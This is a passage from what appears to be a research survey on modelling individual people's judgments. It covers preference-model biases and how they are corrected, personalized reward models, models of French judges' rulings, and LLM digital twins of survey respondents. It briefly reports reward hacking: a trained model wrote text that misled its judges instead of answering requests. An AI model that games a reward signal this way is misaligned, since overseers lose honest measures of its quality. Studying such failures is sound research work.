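Even if the judge learned to evaluate arguments, it may not have learned anything particular to Cooper. In the five-split comparison, Opus 4.8 agreed with Cooper's ratings more closely than the judge trained on them for three passes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says the dataset isn't public, so Opus had probably never seen the ratings and must have relied mostly on the rating instructions and a general ability to assess arguments. Training may only have brought out more of that ability in Qwen.

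*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. The paper scores a model by how well its overall ratings correlate with the experts'. It estimates from the agreement between experts that even an ideal model would reach a correlation of only about 0.85, which leaves about 28 percent of the variance in the ratings unexplained. Any differences between Cooper's personal standards and the other raters' would be somewhere in that 28 percent, mixed with ordinary inconsistency.

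They also report that experts agree with one another much more than models agree with them. A model can therefore still improve a great deal by learning what these experts have in common. But the raters are colleagues who follow the same detailed instructions and have spent hours discussing them, so what they share may be the standard of a small group.

A comparison with a second rater could show whether the judge learned anything specific to Cooper. The simplest version would take held-out critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, and measure how much training on Cooper's ratings reduced the existing judge's error in predicting each person's ratings. If the error fell as much for Oesterheld as for Cooper, the judge probably learned a standard that the two share. A smaller fall for Oesterheld would be ambiguous, because Oesterheld's ratings might just be less consistent and so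 harder to predict.

The two-editor test described earlier would remove this ambiguity. It would need one judge trained on Cooper's ratings, another trained on Oesterheld's ratings of the same critiques, and pairs of critiques that the two people rank in opposite orders, ideally even after double-checking. If both judges learned only the shared standard, they should agree with Cooper equally often on these pairs. If the Cooper-trained judge agrees with Cooper on, say, 70 percent of them and the Oesterheld-trained judge on only 30 percent, each has learned something about its own rater. Both people had rated only 209 of the same critiques by 2025, which is a small set because some would have to be kept for testing and the two mostly agree. But the longer run needed only 262 for training, so the experiment looks possible.

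### Shortcuts in larger preference models

Preference models are ordinarily trained on many people's choices, and researchers have tested much more thoroughly which surface features these models reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite ordinary answers to be longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier on jargon. They then had it rewrite each new version without the added feature and compared the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, they tested 100 pairs and asked three people to judge each pair.

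The preference models favored the altered answer more than 60 percent of the time. They disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4 percent of pairs overall, and in more than 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. Chatbots acting as judges picked the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people picked it about half the time. But a strong preference for a feature isn't always a mistake. The preference models chose lists over prose in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people liked lists too, and the models agreed with them fairly well.

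These preferences may have come from small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of the training data for four of the models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. In the controlled pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. If such a small imbalance can contribute to a strong preference, the much larger difference between human-written and model-written critiques in Cooper's dataset is a serious concern.

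### Attempts to correct the shortcuts

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the unwanted preferences with extra training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the answer people had rejected, and trained the model to keep preferring the answer they had chosen. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, but it didn't fall for every feature.

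| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Before this training, the models did not favor lists or flattery more than people did, so training against these features overcorrected. If an expert values thoroughness, it would do similar harm to remove a preference for length from a model trained to copy that expert's judgments.

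Other researchers correct the finished model without retraining it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five features of style, including length and the number of paragraphs. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the last step of a preference model, which turns an internal description of the text, a list of numbers h, into a score w·h + b. They find the direction C in which h tends to move when a feature such as length changes, and then remove part of the weights in that direction:

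w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. The researchers choose λ separately for each feature so that accuracy on ordinary data doesn't fall too far. They tested five preference models on pairs of answers in which people had preferred the one with the less appealing style. The edit raised the models' agreement with people on these pairs from 32.8 percent to 50.8 percent, which is still no better than guessing.

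Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to get high scores from a preference model, and subtracted points for length. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the length penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused both changes. One way to shorten an answer is to leave out hedging.

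Lamparth and colleagues prove that a test on a fixed set of texts can miss this kind of failure. The test can give identical results whether a correction worked, shifted the problem to another feature or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text. The outcome depends on what a new model writes when it trains against the corrected judge, and the fixed set may contain nothing similar. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to train a model against the corrected judge, or at least have the judge pick the best of many outputs, and then measure both the quality of the results and the features that the correction didn't target. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded.

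### Training another model against the judge

High agreement with the expert is no protection either. In the experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues trained small judges to copy a large one. The judges that scored without reasoning gave a digit from 0 to 9, averaged over the digits' probabilities as in the conceptual-argument judge. Fine-tuning raised the largest such judge's agreement with the large judge from 42 to 88, where 100 is perfect. Yet the large judge's scores still declined with every one of these small judges, though the decline came later with the bigger ones. Giving the largest small judge a list of grading criteria for each task raised its agreement to almost 90 but did not prevent the decline.

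Small judges that had learned to reason like the large one seemed to do much better, because models trained against them also scored highly with the large judge. One of these reasoning judges had an agreement score of 86, slightly below the 88 of the judge that failed. But when the researchers read the most successful model's high-scoring outputs, they found text that misled the judges, including the large one, instead of answering the request. Even a perfect copy of the large judge would therefore have given that text high scores.

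*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training models to write critiques that score well with the conceptual-argument judge as a natural next step, and predicts that reward hacking (high scores without better reasoning) will be a major challenge. Models would write all the critiques in that training. If the judge's gains came mostly from marking down machine prose, they would help little in choosing between these critiques, just as the tone rule was useless on the editor's polished batch. Cooper would have to rate samples of the new critiques during training to show whether they were getting better.

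## How much of an individual can a preference model learn?

Emery Cooper rated more than a thousand critiques, enough to train a model on one person's verdicts alone. Most people will never give that many ratings. A chatbot user might compare a dozen pairs of replies and then lose interest. To build a preference model for such a person, developers usually also use other people's judgments, and how they do this limits what the model can learn about the individual.

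### Shared features and personal weights

The common design gives person u's score for a text x as a weighted sum:

r_u(x) = w_u · f(x) = w_u1 f1(x) + w_u2 f2(x) + … + w_uk fk(x)

A neural network computes the numerical features f1 to fk from the text in the same way for everybody, and only the weights w_u are specific to the person. Hoffman's formulas for clinicians had the same form, but Hoffman knew the cues in advance, whereas here the network has to learn them during training. The scores then go into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual.

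Suppose one feature measures how well a text supports its claims and another measures how lively it is. Anna's weights on them are 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.8.

| Text | Support | Liveliness | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Anna ranks the texts A, B, C and Ben ranks them C, B, A, although both like support and liveliness. The model predicts a 77 percent chance that Anna chooses A over C and a 23 percent chance that Ben does. A single model trained on both people's choices would score A and C the same, because those choices would split evenly between the two texts.

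The design needs few judgments per person because the features are already set and only the weights have to be learned. If the two weights are positive and add up to 1, there is only one number to find. Anna's choice of A over C shows that her weight on support is above 0.5. If she then picks a text that scores one point higher on support and three points lower on liveliness than its rival, the weight must be above 0.75. Real people are less consistent, so finding their weights takes more than two answers. Developers fit the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options from a weighted sum. *LoRe* (2025) keeps the shared features fixed and fits only the new person's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also uses the remaining uncertainty about the weights to select which pair to show next.

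The design can't represent a criterion missing from the shared features. Suppose a third editor, Clara, rejects any text with an invented anecdote, but neither feature measures whether an anecdote is true. Two texts that differ only in this respect have the same features and therefore the same score, whatever Clara's weights are. A thousand more judgments from her wouldn't help. A small number of judgments could even mislead the model. If the invented anecdotes she saw were mostly in lively texts, the model would give liveliness a low weight and mark down lively texts whose anecdotes are true.

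Where the features come from therefore matters a great deal. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested learned features on artificial people. They defined 13 simple properties of a chatbot's reply, such as length and number of adverbs, and made each artificial person like or dislike each one. Some of these people ranked replies for training, and 500 others were kept for the test. The model wasn't given the 13 properties and had to learn useful features from the rankings. Given ten comparisons from a new person, it predicted about 70 percent of that person's other choices.

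The researchers also tried training an ordinary preference model on everyone's rankings without distinguishing between people, then fitting personal weights to its internal features. This did no better than leaving out the personal weights. A likely reason is that if half the people like long replies and half dislike them, length doesn't help predict the pooled choices, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for it.

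More judgments from the same few people don't fully solve the problem either. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error on the whole population. The bound shrinks toward zero as the number of raters grows, but not if the same raters just give more judgments. Their experiment is a favorable case because they built the simulated raters to fit the formula and most of the properties were easy to count. An editor's dislike of unsupported claims is much harder to turn into a feature.

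### Do people differ only in their weights?

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) examined whether real people differ in the way this design assumes. It reanalyzed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people rated mostly faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. It compared four models, each allowing people to differ in more ways than the one before.

| Model | What can differ between people |
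|---|---|
| D0 | Nothing |
| D1 | How much each shared dimension matters, but not which end of it is better |
| D2 | Also which end is better, and how the dimensions combine |
| D3 | Also a personal adjustment for each item, unrelated to the shared dimensions |

If predictions stop improving at D1, for example, people differ mainly in emphasis. Higashi tested the models on people left out of training. The model received some of a person's judgments, reduced them to four numbers, and predicted the rest. For ratings, Higashi measured the correlation between a person's predicted and actual ratings, so a model could gain nothing by learning that someone rates everything highly.

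When a new person's ratings of facial attractiveness were predicted from the average person's ratings, the correlation was 0.590. Using 20 of the new person's own ratings raised it to 0.622. For faces that were in neither that person's sample nor the training data, it rose from 0.416 to 0.441. These gains are small but statistically clear. In most of the face datasets, D2 and D3 added nothing to D1.

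People differed much more about art. In a dataset of 553 raters, 100 ratings from each person raised the correlation from 0.432 with D0 to 0.554 with D1 and 0.575 with D2. The first 20 ratings gave D1 three quarters of its gain. The gain was as large for artworks the model had never seen, so the model had not simply memorized which pictures people liked.

D2 helped because some people's weights had the opposite sign to the consensus. Raters differed most in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art. Most leaned toward figurative art, but 28 percent leaned toward abstract art, so the consensus gets the direction of their preference wrong. They were part of a single-peaked distribution rather than a separate group. Its center was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and a normal distribution centered there would put about 27 percent of people on the abstract side. Fewer people,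 9.6 percent, had weights that went against the consensus overall.

But the share of people who disagree with the consensus depends on who is rating. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, personal weights improved the correlation by only 0.028, and 3.1 percent of the students went against the consensus overall. The students also rated fashion and landscapes, and those who went against the consensus in one of the three domains were no more likely to do so in another. A developer can't assume that someone with contrary taste in paintings will have contrary taste in essays.

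These reversals matter for preference models because some designs don't allow negative weights. *LoRe*, for instance, requires the weights to be zero or more and add up to 1. Such a model can still represent an admirer of abstract art if it has learned one feature that rises with abstraction and another that falls with it. Higashi found that D1 could absorb some reversals in a similar way, so Higashi also estimated the signs directly from each rater's ratings.

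These weights may not be the raters' actual criteria. The dimensions for the artworks came from a general image-recognition model, so a weight on abstraction could partly reflect a taste for certain colors. Even with D2, a correlation of 0.575 leaves about two thirds of the variation in a person's ratings unexplained. Some of that is inconsistency, and some may be criteria like Clara's that the shared dimensions miss. Higashi trained D3 only on faces, so the study doesn't show how much of people's taste in art depends on such criteria. The study was not preregistered, and Higashi worked out the four models after analyzing the first dataset.

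### What can a model predict about a stranger?

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had rated tweets, emails, Reddit comments or conversations with chatbots. Each dataset covered one of five tasks: judging intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. One version received only the text, while others also received the person's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both.

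For new texts rated by people from the training data, the demographic details improved the model's predictions somewhat, and the ID number improved them much more. Giving the model both was no better than giving it the ID alone. For people who were not in the training data, none of this information made a noticeable difference.

An unfamiliar ID number can't help the model predict a new person's judgments. The demographic details didn't help either, which is more informative, because if the model had learned, for example, that older people find emails more polite, knowing a new person's age should have improved its predictions. To find out why the details had helped with familiar people, the researchers separated those with a unique combination of age, gender, race and education from those with a common one. The details substantially improved predictions for the first group but had no consistent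 effect for the second. The model had evidently used the unique combinations to identify individuals and learned their habits.

There may not have been much of a demographic pattern to learn. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the variation in several datasets of this kind. It is also unclear what the model learned about the individuals. Some of the benefit of an ID could come from how a person uses the scale, since a model can predict many ratings correctly by learning only that rater 42 hardly ever calls anything offensive, without learning much about what rater 42 finds offensive. Preference models trained on pairs avoid this problem because a habit of rating everything low affects both texts equally.

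If a new person has already made a few judgments, Higashi's model and the one by Barreto and colleagues can use those judgments in place of an ID. Without any judgments, the models can do little better than predict an average person's judgments. Higashi's results also suggest that demographics are a poor substitute for a person's own judgments. The four numbers inferred from a person's ratings of faces predicted quite well whether that person preferred male or female faces. But they identified which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, the person belonged to only 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

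An early study of language models as personal judges had found the same limit. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models a description of a person and asked which of two answers the person had preferred or given. GPT-4 was right 72.5 percent of the time on average over four datasets. The average was 65 percent without one very easy dataset, in which the right answer openly reflected something in the description.

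One of the other datasets was PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies. GPT-4 was right about 73 percent of the time on PRISM whether it was given the full descriptions or only the least important feature, so it must have been relying almost entirely on what people in general prefer. On a set of 300 survey questions, human readers given the same descriptions were right 63 percent of the time and GPT-4 62 percent. These models are long out of date, but a stronger model can't extract information that a description doesn't contain.

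### Gains over the consensus

More recent models learn from a person's past choices instead. The natural consensus baseline is an ordinary preference model trained on everyone's choices together.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses shared features and personal weights, but also tracks how certain the weights are. This matters because PRISM's participants had only 5.7 conversations each on average. The model turns each of a person's past choices into an estimate of their taste with a margin of error, then combines the estimates so that the more certain ones count for more. It derives the person's weights from how close the combined estimate is to each of a small set of typical tastes learned from everyone.

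Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, have a model write its own grading criteria instead of using fixed features. The model takes a person's past choices and a new request, writes a description of the person and a list of criteria for that request, and then scores the replies. It can therefore use a criterion that nobody specified in advance, but only if the person's past choices hint at it. They tested it on data from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. Other researchers had filtered both datasets to keep difficult cases in which personal taste matters.

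| Test | Consensus baseline | Personalized model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, new people (Lee and colleagues) | 60.2% | 61.6% | 1.4 |
| PRISM, filtered (Zhang and colleagues) | 63.3% | 65.3% | 2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered (Zhang and colleagues) | 67.2% | 72.7% | 5.5 |

The gains are modest, and the filtering probably makes those in the last two rows larger than they would be for ordinary requests. We don't know how consistently these people choose, so we can't tell how much more there was to gain. Simulated users are easier to predict. Lee and colleagues' model was right 95.1 percent of the time for simulated users with very diverse tastes, compared with 90.5 percent for the baseline.

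Personalizing a model can also make it worse. Lee and colleagues tested four earlier personalized models on the same simulated people, and all four did worse than the baseline for people outside the training data. The method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* was right 94.4 percent of the time for people in its training data and 81.1 percent for new people. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, three older personalized models scored about nine points below the baseline. A model that adjusts to a few noisy choices can easily lose more accuracy from the noise than it gains from information about the person.

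Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy further, to 75.9 percent on Chatbot Arena and 68.1 percent on PRISM, by having the model score each reply repeatedly, with 16 scorings based on the person's own history and 8 based on the histories of similar people. The comparison with the baseline is less fair with this method, because averaging many scorings reduces noise even if none of them is personalized.

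When the model used only the 8 similar people's histories, its accuracy fell to 66.9 percent on Chatbot Arena and 57.7 percent on PRISM, well below a single scoring based on the person's own history. This test is similar to the earlier one that gave a model another editor's verdicts. Even the histories of people with similar tastes were a poor replacement, so the model must have been using something particular to the individual.

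*SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for three annotators who compared chatbots' replies on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to role-playing. For each annotator and kind of task, a language model explained ten of the annotator's choices, and the researchers kept the set of explanations that best reproduced those choices. Adding these explanations to the prompts of four judge models raised accuracy by 5.9 to 8.8 points. But without the explanations, the judges had seen no examples from anyone, so the gain combines what was particular to each annotator with what the three had in common. It also includes the benefit of a majority vote over several explanations.

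*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests preference models on questions about art and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. It finds that user profiles contain useful information but that models have trouble using it reliably. It also finds that the best way to add a profile depends on the model.

### The French judges, compared on the same cases

Developers can train a separate model for someone who has left hundreds of verdicts, without needing shared features. Zambrano did this for the 13 judges in the French custody study described earlier. Since 2019, French law has forbidden anyone to reuse judges' names to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. To comply, Zambrano replaced the names with French words and processed them separately from the outcomes.

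The models used extracted facts because the wording of a ruling can reveal the result. France's highest civil court, for example, introduces the appellant's argument with one phrase when it rejects an appeal and a slightly different one when it overturns the lower court. Zambrano suspects that earlier models with accuracies above 95 percent were relying on such phrases as a shortcut.

The best individual model's F1 score of 92.85 percent was measured on 63 rulings by one judge, and the general model's 82.63 percent on 2,376 rulings by many others. The individual model got 60 of the 63 rulings right. In a second run, with the training data balanced a little differently, a model of the same type got 57 right, for an F1 score of 86.54 percent. The general model scored 88.59 percent on the same 63 rulings, so in that run it predicted the judge's rulings better than the individual model did.

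The uneven mix of outcomes also makes the scores unstable. About two thirds of all the rulings placed the child with the mother, ranging from 58 to 75 percent for individual judges. A model could therefore look accurate by always predicting the mother. Zambrano prevented this by calculating F1 separately for each of the three outcomes and averaging them equally. But only 7 of the 63 rulings ordered shared residence, so a third of the score depends on those 7.

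Zambrano also compared the models on the same judge's cases, which is fairer. The table shows those results for each of the three statistical methods, averaged over the 13 judges.

| Method | Judge's own model | General model | Judges whose own model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6% | 79.2% | 13 of 13 |
| Gradient boosting | 81.7% | 78.8% | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector classification | 83.3% | 77.5% | 9 of 13 |

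Knowing the judge therefore added about three to six points, not ten. That is still impressive, because each individual model had only a few hundred rulings to learn from, compared with thousands for the general model.

The failure to transfer between judges was also only partial. A random forest trained on one judge averaged 78.5 percent on another judge's rulings, six points below the other judge's own model but less than one point below the general model. Most of what each model learned would apply to any of these judges.

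Even the remaining advantage may not be entirely personal. When a case involved several children, each child counted as a separate ruling, and siblings often go to the same parent. Zambrano held out a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing. If this split siblings between the training and test data, a judge's own model could have done better because it was trained on rulings about the same families. The general model and the other judges' models would not have had that advantage.

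The models could also have learned the habits of a court. Two of the judges, given the pseudonyms Dacrons and Echevin, sat at Caen, and their random-forest models were almost interchangeable. Dacrons's model scored 86.6 percent on Echevin's rulings, compared with 87.0 percent for Echevin's own model, and Echevin's model did slightly better on Dacrons's rulings than Dacrons's own. But Dacrons's model also did slightly better on a Lyon judge's rulings than that judge's own model, so a shared court can't be the whole explanation. Some judges may weigh the facts in much the same way.

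## Do simulated survey respondents answer like the person they copy?

Zambrano's models were given hundreds of rulings of the kind they had to predict. A digital twin usually has no such record, and it has to answer new questions as a real person would, often on subjects the person has never mentioned. Since it can't simply copy earlier verdicts, a twin that does this well could have learned what the person cares about, or it could be giving the answer most people give, or the one typical of people of the same age and politics.

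### How researchers build and score a twin

Most researchers build a twin by prompting alone. The prompt contains an interview transcript or a list of the person's past survey answers, then another question and an instruction to answer it as that person. The person has already answered this question, but the researchers leave that answer out of the prompt so they can compare it with the twin's.

On multiple-choice questions, accuracy is often the share of answers that match exactly. On rating scales, researchers often give partial credit. They divide the distance between the two answers by the scale's range and subtract the result from 1. If a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Partial credit makes every twin look better, since even one that always picks the middle of the scale scores at least 0.5.

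### Interviews with 1,052 people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer spend about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their lives and their views on social issues. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a standard survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

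The first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reported that twins built from the interviews reproduced participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. Twins given only demographic facts reached about 70 percent, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026). *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes 83 and 74 percent from a revision of the study, along with 80 percent for the personality test and 66 percent for the games.

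The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the much older GPT-4o and reports raw accuracy on 150 survey questions. The last column of the table shows this accuracy divided by the participants' own test-retest agreement.

| What the model received | Exact matches | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the sample's commonest answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
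| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Demographic facts added only about one point to the consensus baseline, so the demographic twins' normalized score of 0.76 comes almost entirely from consensus. The interview and survey answers together added 13.5 points. Test-retest agreement isn't a true ceiling, but by the earlier reasoning, this gain is between 45 and 67 percent of what any model could have added. It is much larger than the gain from the personalized preference models, though the twins also had far more information about each person.

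The simulated respondents' accuracy depended little on how the participants spoke. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with bullet points that kept the content but not the wording, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent.

However, much of the useful content was factual. The researchers found that the interviews contained a direct answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. A model can infer this without knowing what the participant values.

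The economic games are closer to a judgment with criteria, because players have to weigh their own money against fairness and trust. The richer information did not help there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, and those with demographic facts by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and the participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without showing how they act on them when money is at stake. This is the difference between stated reasons and criteria. Coauthor Michael Bernstein said in Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality* that a two-hour interview captures nothing like the whole person but seems to be enough for a sense of their attitudes.

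Three of the authors have since cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They collected the data before founding it but revised the study afterwards.

### Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study

Park and colleagues have not released the interviews, which are hard to anonymize, so many other researchers use a public dataset called Twin-2K-500. Olivier Toubia and colleagues created it by surveying 2,058 Americans in four waves. The survey covers demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. Respondents also took part in classic experiments on biased judgment and decided whether they would buy a product at a given price.

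Toubia's team tested the twins on 88 withheld questions from 17 tasks. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) counts 500 input questions in addition to these 88, but *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) includes the 88 in the 500. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that twins built with GPT-4.1-mini predicted the withheld answers with 71.7 percent accuracy, about 88 percent of the participants' own consistency.

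This first test did not include models without the survey answers, so it couldn't show how much the answers contributed. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment that included this comparison. They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes toward hiring algorithms. GPT-4.1 then acted as each person's twin and answered the same questions, with that person's complete Twin-2K-500 answers in the prompt.

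| What the model received | Accuracy, with partial credit | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the person's survey answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had simulated twins that gave higher answers. It was 0.20, so the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Giving the model hundreds of a person's survey answers raised its accuracy by 1.4 points over a model with no information about the person, with no statistically detectable improvement over a model given 14 demographic facts.

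### How a twin can be accurate without being individual

Suppose four people rate something on a scale from 1 to 7. One set of twins predicts the average answer for everyone, while another puts the four people in the right order but predicts each answer one point too high.

| Person | Own answer | Average for everyone | One point too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 |
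| D | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 |

The first set is more accurate, although it contains no information about individuals. (Its correlation is undefined because its answers never vary, but Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.) When most people answer near the middle, a twin can score well on accuracy by answering near the middle too.

The opposite also happened in the mega-study. On a question about feeling a lack of control, replacing demographic facts with the full survey history raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins given the full history were much better at distinguishing people who felt less in control from those who felt more, and a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed this.

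Correlations can also mislead. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 interview study computed them across one person's answers to many questions, instead of across many people's answers to one question. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, for example, so by that measure a twin that only reproduced the average personality would correlate quite well with almost anyone.

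Average error is least informative about unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three open models a person's social-media posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. They compared the results with answers the models gave without the posts, and with scores drawn from the general population. The posts did not consistently improve the models' answers. The models did best for people who scored near the middle on a trait. For people at the extremes, the models often gave answers that scored close to the middle, or they did well at one end of the trait and badly at the other, as a model would if it answered as an extravert for everyone.

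When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores instead of posts, it produced fairly consistent answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. Failure to understand the questionnaire therefore does not fully explain the models' errors. These are old models, and posts provide much less information than a two-hour interview, so newer twins may well do better. But their developers would still need to report results separately for people at the extremes.

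### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins differed from people. The twins were too similar to one another (insufficient individuation), and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They relied too heavily on demographic facts (stereotyping) and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics (representation bias). Their ideological biases included expressing more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts did. They were also hyper-rational, for example answering perfectly on questions that people often got wrong.

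Part of the evidence for stereotyping is that the full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic twins than to those of the actual people, with average differences of 0.13 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that could be partly because both kinds of twin run on the same model and share its tendencies, while people's answers include inconsistency that no twin could match. The correlation rose only slightly, from 0.15 for the demographic twins to 0.20 for the full twins, which is better evidence that the full twins made little use of the rest of the survey history.

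### Why did some twins do so much better?

A weak model doesn't seem to explain the mega-study's results. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Centaur and other models, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23, with GPT-4.1. The lack of interviews doesn't obviously explain the results either, since Park and colleagues' twins did equally well with survey answers alone.

The survey histories may contain little that is relevant to the new questions. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained a separate ordinary statistical model for each outcome on other participants' survey histories and their answers to the new question. Even when the models were trained on 650 people, their predictions for new people correlated with the actual answers at less than 0.29. The twins, which were given no one's answers to the new questions, matched the correlation of a statistical model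 trained on about 180 people. This suggests that the twins were not missing much useful information in the histories.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's results suggest that a twin's accuracy depends heavily on how the new questions relate to the old ones. They used three fairly small open models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, to build twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey not designed for this purpose. Each twin received up to 766 of a person's answers and had to predict 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, with partial credit on scales, and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the mega-study's. In one set-up, giving Qwen 3 personal information raised its accuracy by 10.8 points.

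Kinzinger and Hartmann attribute the difference mainly to the panel having more information that distinguishes people. But they also chose the withheld questions at random from the same pool as the input questions, so a twin often had the person's answers to closely related questions. Someone who rents a home, for example, is unlikely to report paying off a mortgage. About two thirds of the withheld questions concerned migration, housing, work or income, and only 3.8 percent concerned attitudes, values and personality. The high correlation therefore mostly shows that the facts of a person's life predict one another. It is little evidence of whether these twins would share the person's judgments, which many of the mega-study's questions asked for.

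The extra information helped most on questions where the consensus was a poor predictor. Twins given all the information were more accurate than twins given only demographics, by 8.6 points on the third of questions that were hardest for an uninformed model and by 2.2 points on the easiest third.

### Which information about the person helps?

With all the information included, Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins were more accurate when they saw the original questions and answers than when they saw a written summary. One person had chosen "does not apply at all", the lowest of six points, for getting annoyed when others take attention away from her. The summary said only that she does not get annoyed, leaving out how strongly she had answered.

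A summary can also help if it picks out the right things. Ye and colleagues had a language model turn each person's Twin-2K-500 survey history into three profiles: one of who the person is and what they know and believe, one of how they reason under uncertainty, and one of what they value. They tested the profiles on 100 people with two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini. Using all three profiles instead of the raw history raised accuracy by 1.27 points with nano and 1.19 points with mini.

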